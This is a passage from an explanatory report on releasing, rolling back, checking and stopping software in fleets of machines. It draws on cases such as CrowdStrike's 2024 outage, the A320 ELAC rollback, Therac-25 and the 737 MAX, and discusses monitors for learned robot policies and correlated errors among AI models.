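The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre correctly over the launch site. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the critical settings. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, later suspended a remote pilot's licence over safety violations at the show. The errors investigators identified were in settings people had entered, and there was no sign that a learned model was involved.

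## Releasing updates in stages and undoing them

In a staged rollout, a fleet operator sends a software update to a small part of the fleet and expands the release only if the results are good. A bad update then harms fewer machines, and engineers have time to notice the fault. The Melbourne drone operator took a similar precaution by testing the wind with single drones.

### From simulation to the whole fleet

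A careful release usually begins in simulation, where engineers run the new version through recorded and invented situations. Simulation requires few resources and can include dangerous events, but it covers only situations that somebody recorded or thought of.

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the new version runs on real machines beside the old one. Both receive the same sensor data, but only the old version controls the machine, and engineers study the cases where the two disagree. Because the new version can't cause harm, the operator can run it on every machine that has enough computing power. The example fleet of 4,000 machines would log 96,000 machine-hours a day, so a fault that appears once in 10,000 machine-hours would occur about ten times a day.

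Those ten cases may be hard to find. If the versions disagree once every ten hours for harmless reasons, the fleet produces about 9,600 harmless disagreements a day. Silent running also can't show how the new version copes with the results of its own actions. Even if it would have steered further left, the next camera image comes from a car that the old version steered. Comparing the versions also misses any mistake that both make.

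The operator then gives the new version control of a small group of machines, often called a canary group after the birds miners used to detect gas. If the results are good, the operator extends the update to larger groups, called rings, and then to the rest of the fleet.

The decision to widen a release is easier to trust if the person or committee making it did not write the software. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee decided to send out the school-bus repair, according to the recall report published by NHTSA. Companies can also automate the decision for faults that are easy to measure, such as software crashes.

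Useful measurements for a robot fleet include collisions, emergency stops, requests for help and human interventions, all per machine-hour. The operator should compare the first machines to get an update with similar machines still running the old version in the same places on the same days. Otherwise a week of good weather could make a worse release look better. It also helps to write down the criteria for stopping or expanding the rollout in advance, such as stopping after any injury and expanding only after 30,000 machine-hours, because people are tempted to explain away a bad result once a launch date is near.

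### How long the first group needs

If a fault appears at random and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

chance = 1 − exp(−rate × machine-hours)

Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 machine-hours and the first group has 40 machines that run all day. Together they run 960 machine-hours a day, so the chance of seeing the fault on the first day is 1 − exp(−0.096), or about 9%. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 machine-hours, which takes the group about 31 days. If the machines work only eight hours a day, reaching that total takes about 94 days.

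The table shows a faster plan for the fleet of 4,000, with a week at each stage. Each percentage is the chance of having seen the fault by the end of that stage.

| Machines with the new version | Total machine-hours so far | Fault once in 10,000 hours | Once in 100,000 hours | Once in 1 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,720 | 49% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| 400 | 73,920 | Over 99.9% | 52% | 7% |
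| 4,000 | 745,920 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 53% |

Releasing an update to a small group first reduces the number of failures that occur while people investigate the first one, though it doesn't prevent that first failure. If the investigation takes three days, a fault that appears once in 10,000 machine-hours will cause about 0.3 more failures among 40 machines, compared with 29 among 4,000. The benefit is larger for a fault that stops every updated machine at once, because the operator loses 40 machines instead of 4,000.

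The formula assumes that the old version never fails in the same way, so a single failure is enough to show that the new version is at fault. If the old version fails once in 10,000 machine-hours and the new version doubles that rate, 40 machines will have about six failures in a month instead of three. A rule that stops the release at seven failures would catch the worse version only about 39% of the time and would stop about 3% of harmless releases. The 40 machines would have to run for roughly four months to catch nine in ten such faulty releases with about a 5% chance of stopping a harmless one.

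Staged rollout is even harder in surgery because machines perform few operations. If each hospital performs five navigated operations a week, a first group of 20 hospitals performs 100 a week. The group would need almost six years to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 operations. Staged rollout can protect surgical patients from common faults, but hospitals can't rely on it to find rare ones.

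### What stages miss

The steady rate in the formula is often unrealistic. A fault that needs snow won't appear in June, however many machines have the release. Shared triggers such as storms pose a similar problem, because the test has to last long enough to include one. If storms come on 1 day in 100, a 31-day test has only a 27% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require almost 300 days. Adding machines in the same city wouldn't help. Engineers can instead test the release on recorded storms, or release it first in a city where storms are common.

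The first group can also differ from the rest of the fleet. Companies often start with their own employees or with volunteers, who may have newer machines and tolerate more problems. The TruDi recall involved only two models of curette. If 5% of hospitals used a particular instrument, a random group of ten hospitals would have about a 60% chance of including none that used it. A group chosen to cover every combination of hardware and software is better than a random one, though there can be too many combinations to cover.

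Some effects appear only after most machines have the update. If 40 cars out of 4,000 start using a quiet side street, they save time, but all 4,000 would block it. Extra demand on remote helpers can also be hard to notice in a small first group. In the earlier example, ten helpers could answer 300 requests an hour and 1,000 cars made 200. If a release doubles the number of requests per car, updating ten cars raises the total only to 202, but updating all 1,000 raises it to 400, and the queue grows by 100 cars an hour. Engineers can catch this by multiplying the first group's requests per car by the size of the fleet, but a traffic jam is harder to predict that way.

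People may see the harm without recognising it as a fault. Waymo's engineers only later understood that the first school-bus case was part of a pattern. If staff recognise one failure in ten, a first group of 40 must run for about 312 days instead of 31. Waiting longer may not help if nobody measures the right thing. Radiotherapy staff at CoxHealth, for example, treated patients for five years without finding their calibration error.

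### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services.

CrowdStrike's sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. The company released new versions, including their machine-learning models, in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company also sent out small files of attack patterns, called Rapid Response Content, so that the sensor could respond quickly to new threats. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*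 (2024), these files went through automated checks, but it was only after the crash that the company planned to stagger their release.

The underlying fault had reached customers months earlier, in a release that did go through stages. Version 7.11 of the sensor, which became generally available on February 28, 2024, introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), this did no harm at first because the last field held a wildcard, which matches anything, both in the tests and in the first patterns that customers received. The sensor therefore never looked for the missing value.

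On July 19, CrowdStrike released two new patterns, one of which had a real condition in the 21st field. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the pattern because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.

Releasing the July file in stages would almost certainly have exposed this fault. Computers crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain common kind of notification, so an hour on 1,000 computers would probably have been enough. In the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it, the file reached an average of more than 100,000 computers a minute. Staging the sensor release could not have exposed the fault, because no pattern that could trigger it existed when the sensor was released.

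Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but it did not repair those that had. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so a computer could crash again before it received a correction. GeekWire reported that CrowdStrike's fix involved starting each machine in safe mode and deleting the file. By July 29, the number of sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

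The machine-learning models were not at fault. CrowdStrike describes the July patterns as behavioural rules, separate from the sensor's AI.

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and added a check that keeps the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also began releasing pattern files in stages, waiting after each stage to collect data and rolling the files back if problems appear. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the sensor can now detect repeated crashes and automatically put the computer into safe mode, which can help even when the staged release misses a fault.

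Customers can now set separate update schedules for test computers, workstations and critical systems, or keep a computer on one version of the patterns. Updating critical systems last is sensible for each customer, but then a fault that affects only those systems won't appear until the final stage. A computer kept on old patterns also lacks protection against new attacks.

### The A320 rollback

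In November 2025, Airbus told airlines to remove a software version from about 6,000 airliners, roughly half of the 11,300 A320-family aircraft in operation (RNZ, 2025). This was probably the largest rollback ever of software that controls aircraft in flight.

The action followed an incident on October 30, 2025, when the nose of a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet dropped without a command. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigator, BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

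Airbus suspected the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) warned that the ELAC B model was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the computer could move the elevators in a way that overloaded the aircraft's structure. SCSC's *Safety Systems* (2026) explains that a high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. Earlier software versions on the same hardware did not have the vulnerability, which suggests that the problem was how L104 handled corrupted data. No public account mentions a learned model.

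Whether this caused the JetBlue incident remains uncertain. Radiation levels that day were unremarkable, according to a Space.com report quoted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*, and Airbus's explanation puzzled some space weather scientists. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), an order from the EU's aviation regulator, still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Acting before the cause was certain still made sense, because a strong solar storm could expose many aircraft to the same trigger at once.

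On November 28, Airbus told airlines to return to version L103+ before the next flight. EASA and the FAA made this compulsory the same day. An aircraft away from its maintenance base could make up to three flights without passengers to reach one. By December 1, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change, according to Airbus (2025).

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied to 2,007 aircraft in the United States, but only about 550 had a configuration that needed the change. The FAA estimated three hours of work for each, costing $255 before any parts.

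The work was simple for most aircraft. A mechanic carried a device called a data loader into the cockpit and copied the old software to both flight computers through a cable. Requiring a cable makes remote attacks harder but prevents an airline from changing its whole fleet at once. Reuters' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus* (2025) reports that at least one major airline did not have enough data loaders. Airbus also lacked up-to-date information on which aircraft had which version, and its alert did not list serial numbers, so airlines had to work out which of their jets to change. To roll back quickly, an operator needs an accurate record of every machine's software version before anything goes wrong.

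### Why a rollback can fail

Machines need a separate recovery program that works even when the main software doesn't, because keeping the old software does not guarantee a working rollback. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers, which then could not reliably receive a correction.

Hardware can also prevent a return to earlier software. Some older A320s could not load it through a cable and needed replacement computers. The first estimate was 1,000 aircraft, but the actual number was smaller, according to industry sources in Reuters' *Airbus eases estimate of A320 recall impact, sources say* (2025). In a robot fleet, the newest machines may be the ones that cannot go back, because an older version may not support a camera that the manufacturer introduced later.

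A rollback can cause errors if the new version changed the format of stored data. Suppose the new version saves distances in millimetres and the old one uses centimetres. After a rollback, the old version reads an obstacle 500 mm away as 500 cm away, and the robot drives into it. Engineers can avoid this by first releasing a version that reads both formats but still writes the old one. They switch to the new format only after every machine can read it, and they keep a backup of the old data. Teams may be tempted to skip this process because it takes an extra release.

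The old version can also have defects. On the A320neo family, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2022-0028* (2022) had already ordered airlines to replace versions L98 to L103. Simulations had found that the aircraft could become unstable after take-off if two or three airspeed sensors gave the same wrong reading, though this had never happened in service. L103+ corrected the problem, so going back to plain L103 would have removed a suspected defect but brought back this known one.

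Going back to an old version, even a sound one, removes whatever the new one added. L104 was part of a safety upgrade, and a FlightGlobal headline, linked in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, described it as designed to protect against loss of control in flight. The rollback removed that benefit along with the vulnerability. EASA's 2025 order allowed only L103+ as a replacement. Its July 2026 order also allows later approved versions and requires airlines to update their flight manuals to match the aircraft's configuration. People who have learned how the new version behaves need to know when the old one has been restored.

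If a fleet trains on its own experience, restoring the old model doesn't remove the data recorded while the faulty one was in control. The next model trained on that data could learn the same mistake. The operator has to label all data with the model version that produced it and decide what to discard.

### When a repair can't wait

A staged rollout is a poor way to deliver an urgent repair, because most machines keep the old fault until the last stage. Suppose a known fault causes 4 failures a day in the fleet of 4,000. If the operator has the repair on 1% of the machines for the first week and 10% for the second, the fleet has about 53 more failures than if every machine had received a perfect repair at once.

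But the repair might be faulty too. If a bad repair would stop all 4,000 machines, and releasing it in stages would limit that to 40, then staging prevents 3,960 failures. If every failure is equally harmful, staging does less harm on average when the chance of such a bad repair is above about 1.3%. The chance may well be higher than that for repairs that engineers write under pressure. If a fleet-wide stoppage is worse than the same number of separate failures, staging is worthwhile at an even lower chance.

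The stages can also be shorter when an update is urgent. CrowdStrike needed to respond to new attacks quickly, so a month-long rollout would have made its pattern files nearly useless. But a shorter rollout can still catch a fault that crashes computers almost at once. Waymo released even its urgent school-bus repair in stages, taking 12 days to reach every car.

Returning to software with a long record is less risky than rushing out new code. EASA had required airlines to install L103+ or a later version on A320neo-family aircraft since 2022, so Airbus had good reason to expect it to work. This made an immediate change to 6,000 aircraft much easier to defend than a switch to new code would have been. Tesla made a similar choice when it withdrew a faulty release within about a day.

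Caution can prolong exposure to a fault that has no quick fix. AirPro News' *Boeing 737 MAX Navigation Glitch Delays Fix Until 2028* (2026) concerns a software anomaly discovered in 2024. A four-year wait can be acceptable if crews have a reliable way to avoid the trigger, but the operator then depends on that workaround until the fix arrives.

### What the rules require

The main rules on updates to medical devices and vehicles mostly require companies to assess a change, test it and keep records. They leave the pace of the release to the company, and none of them requires a staged rollout.

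In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device normally needs the FDA to review it again. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes certain changes in advance so that the company can make them without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their benefits and risks. A plan can include a staged release, but neither the law nor the guidance requires one.

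These plans make it easier to correct a model quickly. They also mean the FDA doesn't examine each retrained version before it reaches hospitals, so the company's own tests matter more. The FDA's new quality rule, in force since February 2, 2026, adopts the international standard ISO 13485. Manufacturers have to review and verify design changes before putting them into effect, but they don't have to release them to a small group first.

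UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for vehicles in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates. The manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive each update, confirm that the update is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects safety or any feature that regulators have approved. The regulation does not require manufacturers to release updates in stages.

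The regulation requires that a vehicle be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if a wireless update fails or stops partway through. This requirement doesn't cover a faulty update that installs correctly, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. The United States has not adopted the regulation. NHTSA does not approve ordinary vehicle updates before release and relies mainly on recalls after a defect appears.

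China's standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, began to apply to new vehicle types on January 1, 2026. It closely resembles the UN regulation and also lets manufacturers decide whether to release updates in stages.

A rule that required the same stages for everyone would be hard to write. A month with 40 machines is reasonable for a new taxi release, far too slow for a patch against an active attack, and too short to reveal a rare surgical fault. Regulators could instead require each company to state in advance how many machine-hours or operations each stage will include and what result would stop the release, and to justify skipping any stage. Under this rule, CrowdStrike would have had to explain why it released its sensor in stages but not its pattern files.

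## Independent checks and mixed software versions

A staged rollout can miss a fault that is rare or appears only in unusual weather, so a fleet also needs checks that limit the harm once faulty software is running on every machine. A check is useful only if it still works when the software it is checking is wrong. Two programs from different companies are not fully independent if they use the same camera, because a smear on the lens can cause errors in both.

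| What the check has of its own | What can go wrong if it shares this |
|---|---|
| Sensor | One wrong distance reading misleads both the planner and the check |
| Reference | Staff calibrate both instruments against the same wrong weight |
| Code | Both programs use a geometry library with a bug in it |
| Training data | Neither model has ever seen a pickup towed backwards |
| Power | One failed supply turns off the main computer and the emergency brake |

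Few checks have all five. The postal dose audits in radiotherapy, for example, have their own sensor and reference.

Adding sensors does not always add independent checks. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues that engineers should judge a set of sensors by the failure conditions it covers rather than by their number. For example, a radar still measures distance when the sun blinds a camera. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a software fault can freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it, in which case having different sensors may not help.

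### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

An interlock physically prevents a dangerous action, as when a microwave oven turns off if someone opens the door. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine needed good interlocks because it could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. For X-rays, a turntable moved a metal target into place, and the machine fired a very strong electron beam at it. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the beam could hit the patient directly.

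The Therac-6 and Therac-20 used software mainly for convenience. On the later Therac-25, the designers removed many of the hardware interlocks and relied on software for the safety checks, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Only 11 of the machines were in use, and the accidents happened at four hospitals.

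Investigators found two separate software errors. In Texas, the machine could miss a correction if the operator edited the treatment settings within about eight seconds. In Washington State, a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and the software then skipped its check of the turntable.

The Therac-20 had the same editing error as the Therac-25, but the error only blew fuses, because the Therac-20's hardware interlocks did not depend on the software. The Therac-25 measured its own beam, but the misdirected beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the detectors, which then indicated a low dose.

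In February 1987, the manufacturer announced changes that included a circuit to shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was at an unsafe level. Leveson and Turner note that this circuit protected against a wide range of software errors and hardware failures, including undiscovered ones. It would probably not have caught a calibration error like the one at CoxHealth, where doses averaged about 50% too high and each pulse would have looked normal.

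### Limits on speed and force

A hard limit caps how fast a machine can move or how hard it can push, whatever its software commands. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so an arm with an effective mass of 20 kg carries 10 joules at 1 metre per second but only about 0.6 joules at a quarter of that speed. Such a limit works even if engineers do not know how a learned model might fail.

A speed limit cannot prevent a slow mistake, such as a surgical drill advancing into the wrong place at 1 mm per second. Where engineers put the limit also matters. If it is stored in a settings file, a bad software release can change it on every robot, whereas a limit built into the motor's electronics stays the same.

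### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air seemed too steep. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS acted on bad data from a single sensor and forced two aircraft into repeated dives that the pilots could not stop, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Levin (2020) in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*.

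Each crash began with a problem in one aircraft's sensor. Indonesian investigators of the earlier crash found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor by about 21 degrees. The shared fault was in the design of MCAS, which was ordinary software rather than a learned model. That design made every aircraft of the type respond to one bad reading in the same dangerous way.

Boeing in effect relied on the pilots as the independent check, and WHYY reports that Boeing's engineers made faulty assumptions about how the pilots would react.

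The redesign that the FAA approved in 2020 compares the two sensors as an independent check and keeps MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also limits MCAS to acting once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome MCAS by pulling back on the control column.

Comparing two sensors can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. The 737 MAX can fly safely with MCAS off, so a disagreement between two sensors is enough reason to switch it off. A machine that cannot operate without the measurement needs a third sensor to identify the faulty one, and even then two sensors with the same error will outvote the correct one.

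### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which lets a machine use a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. The complex controller normally runs the machine. The backup is a much simpler, thoroughly verified controller that can do little more than keep the machine safe. A small decision program switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state in which the backup could no longer keep it safe.

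For a robot approaching an obstacle, the simple controller might only brake. It has to take over when the remaining distance falls to:

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, needs 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 m to stop. The robot will still stop in time even if the complex controller is a learned model with any number of faults.

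But this depends on the measured distance being correct. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.5 m, braking starts too late and the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second. The decision program therefore needs a sensor that the complex controller's faults can't affect, and someone has to check that sensor's calibration separately.

Simplex also requires a simple action that is always safe. Braking is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but a surgical robot that freezes while a patient is bleeding may make things worse. In a fleet, every machine has the same takeover rule, so a rule that is too cautious in fog could stop all of them at once.

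### Monitoring a learned policy

Some failures, such as a robot repeatedly trying to fold a shirt the wrong way, are hard to express as a distance or a force. Researchers have therefore built monitors for the learned policy, the model that turns camera images into movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one called Sentinel, which Agia and his colleagues first published in 2024.

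Sentinel combines two detectors. The robot's control policy plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. One detector adds up how much the overlapping parts differ over time and raises an alarm when the total is higher than in 95% of successful runs. The other detector is GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that checks video of the robot for progress. It took about 14 seconds to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough to detect a stuck robot.

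The researchers tested Sentinel on a real robot pushing a chair, with ten failed runs and ten successful ones.

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between plans | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o watching video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Both together | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Catching all ten is a good result, but a monitor that catches only 74% of failures would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time. Agia states that the method has no formal guarantee of detecting failures. The method also detects failures only as they happen.

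False alarms matter more in a fleet than in a laboratory. If 4,000 robots each do 50 tasks a day and the monitor wrongly stops 10% of them, people have to handle about 20,000 false alarms a day. If each person can handle 30 an hour, about 28 people would have to be on duty at all times. Models newer than GPT-4o would probably do better, but even a 1% rate would mean 2,000 false alarms a day.

The detector that compares plans is less independent than the video model. It uses the policy's own output, so it misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, it caught only 44% of them, and adding the video model raised this to 93%. The video model is separate from the policy, but both depend on what the cameras show.

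### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, an older technique, several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides the output. If each of three programs fails independently once in 1,000 runs, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran each program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had tested heavily beforehand.

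Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The students had worked separately but found the same things difficult. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Programs from both universities shared faults, including the program by the most experienced real-time programmer.

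Voting still helped a lot. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that groups of three programs failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed about once in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

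Critics argued that a more disciplined way of developing the programs would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this. They added that a NASA-led study had also found that failures were not independent, even though its 20 programs were written by a method closer to the one the critics recommended. Nobody can tell from a single application how large the effect is in others. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence for software that must almost never fail.

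Teams that work from the same specification will also share any mistake in it. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents have come from such mistakes, such as an omitted condition, rather than from coding errors. If three companies had each implemented the original MCAS specification perfectly, all three versions would still have pushed the nose down.

The main objection used to be that N versions cost about N times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap enough that people are trying the idea again. But if one language model writes all the versions, they may share even more faults than the students' programs did.

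### Shared errors among AI models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 language models made the same mistakes, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on another, where it would give 13%. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So although better models make fewer mistakes, a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

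Some of this agreement may come from the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models gave the same wrong answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often every model in a large group fails at once. On 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%, all 67 models from 21 providers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the chance of all 67 failing together would have been practically zero. A statistical model that accounted for correlation using only how often each pair of models failed together predicted 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. With only 17 such questions, though, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

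For two models, the chance that both are wrong depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation r between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated, but 4.2% of the time when the correlation is 0.36. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. By the same calculation, replacing one of two same-family models with a model from another family would lower the 4.2% only to 3.3%. Keeping both models in the same family but reducing each one's error rate from 10% to 7% would lower it to 2.8%.

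Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the models' judgements, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. An operator choosing a second model as a check should therefore probably care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

Giving reviewers different evidence may help more than using different models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three reviewers who approve an action by majority vote after receiving faulty evidence. Changing only the models reduced unsafe approvals from 97.3% to 96.8%, while giving the reviewers separate sources of evidence reduced them to 6.7%. The researchers programmed the reviewers to depend on the evidence, so the exact numbers mean little, but by the same reasoning, a second sensor should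 be a better check than a second model that uses the same camera.

### From text to robots

These tests show that buying models from two companies does not make their errors independent, but they cannot show how often two robots would fail together, because a robot works with images and forces, can often correct a small mistake, and usually meets a problem at a different time from other robots. Even with text, the result depends on the form of the task. Chen gave models 79 science questions, and at least one model got each question right when they were multiple choice, but every model failed on 10 of them when the models had to write their own answers.

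The closest evidence for vehicles comes from *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026), which tested models that find objects in images from a driving simulator. One model made errors on about 19% of objects. Two versions of the same design, YOLO, were both wrong on about 15%, and the best pair of different designs on about 7%. Five different models were all wrong on about 4%, and no voting rule can correct those errors.

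Variety therefore helped much more here than in the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, though only in one simulated town. The benefit was also easy to lose. The best single model scored 0.588 on a standard accuracy measure. Keeping every object found by at least half of four models raised the score only to 0.609, and adding a fifth, weaker model lowered it to 0.559.

There is less evidence for robots that handle objects. *FailureSpot* (2026) observes that different policies tend to fail in different ways. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that every policy it tested had trouble with physical execution, such as keeping a stable grip. These findings are compatible, but neither paper measured whether two policies fail at the same moment.

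### Two versions in one fleet

A fleet operator can also run one software version on half the machines and another on the rest, to keep some of the fleet working if one version fails. Their outputs aren't combined by voting, so each machine still fails whenever its own version does.

Suppose each software version has a 1% chance per year of a fault that stops every machine running it. The table shows the effect on the invented fleet of 4,000 machines.

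| Fleet | Chance that half stops | Chance that all stop at once | Average stopped per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 0 | 1% | 40 |
| Two versions with separate faults | 2% | Almost 0 | 40 |
| Two versions with a third of faults in common | 1.3% | 0.3% | 40 |

Mixing software versions across a fleet doesn't change the average number of machines that stop. It makes the worst days rarer and less severe, but it makes bad days more common. If harm grows with the square of the number of machines that stop, running two versions with separate faults halves the expected harm, and running two that share a third of their faults reduces it by a third. An operator of parcel robots would gain almost nothing from mixing versions.

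Running two versions has considerable drawbacks. Engineers have to test both, and find and repair the faults in each. Each version also runs for half as many machine-hours, so rare faults take longer to appear. A fault that occurs once in a million machine-hours has a 95% chance of appearing within about 31 days if 4,000 machines run all day, but within about 62 days if only 2,000 do. If the same engineers have to maintain both versions, each may be less reliable than a single version would have been, which would worsen the average in the table.

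The versions can also interact badly. If one version makes cars wait for others to go first at a junction, and the other makes them wait until the road is clear, two cars running different versions may block each other, even though each version would work well in a fleet that used only that one. Remote assistants would also have to remember which version a car was running when they helped it.

A cheaper option is to keep part of the fleet one software release behind. This would have protected those cars from Waymo's school-bus fault but not from its older problem with floods, and it would delay their fixes.

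For most fleets, a simple check with its own sensor is probably a better use of money than a complete second version of the software. Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate all their software and that engineers would more likely protect only the most critical functions. A second version makes more sense when a city depends on the machines and half a fleet is far better than none, as with ambulances or hospital equipment.

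## Kill switches and safe stopping

When a fault gets past the tests and checks, the operator can still order the machines to stop. A kill switch is a command or device that overrides normal control to stop one machine, a group or the whole fleet. It is hard to design because a machine that stops in the wrong place or the wrong way can also hurt people.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Safety engineers divide stops into three categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* defines them according to a European standard, and Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives closely matching definitions from the US standard NFPA 79.

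| Category | What happens | A robot arm carrying a heavy part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | The arm coasts, drops or locks, depending on its brakes |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine, then lose power | The arm slows under control and then goes dead |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine and keep their power | The arm slows and holds the part in place |

Cutting the power at once can lengthen the stopping distance, because the motors often do the braking. Suppose a cart's motors can slow it at 2 metres per second squared, and friction alone at only 0.5. If the cart is moving at 2 metres per second, it stops in 1 metre with power and 4 metres without. However, a controlled stop (category 1 or 2) needs working motors and electronics, so cutting the power immediately (category 0) is the better choice if those have failed.

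wenglor's *Stop Category* notes that categories 0 and 1 are allowed in an emergency and category 2 is not. This makes sense in a factory, where a machine with live motors could start moving again while someone is reaching into it. It makes less sense for a machine that has to hold something up.

### A safe state for each machine

The stop categories describe what happens to the motors, while the minimal risk condition also covers where the machine ends up and what it does there. This condition is only the least dangerous state the machine can still reach, so a designer needs to rank several options. For a driverless car, these might be a depot, a parking space, the hard shoulder and, as a last resort, stopping in the traffic lane with hazard lights on.

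A car travelling at 108 km/h on a motorway and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 5 seconds, after 75 m, and is then a stationary obstacle in fast traffic. To reach an exit 2 km away instead, it would need to keep steering and detecting other vehicles for more than a minute. That may require backup sensors and a backup computer, because the fault could be in the main ones. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules, requires companies to describe how a car would stop after a failure, including how it would move clear of the traffic lanes where practicable.

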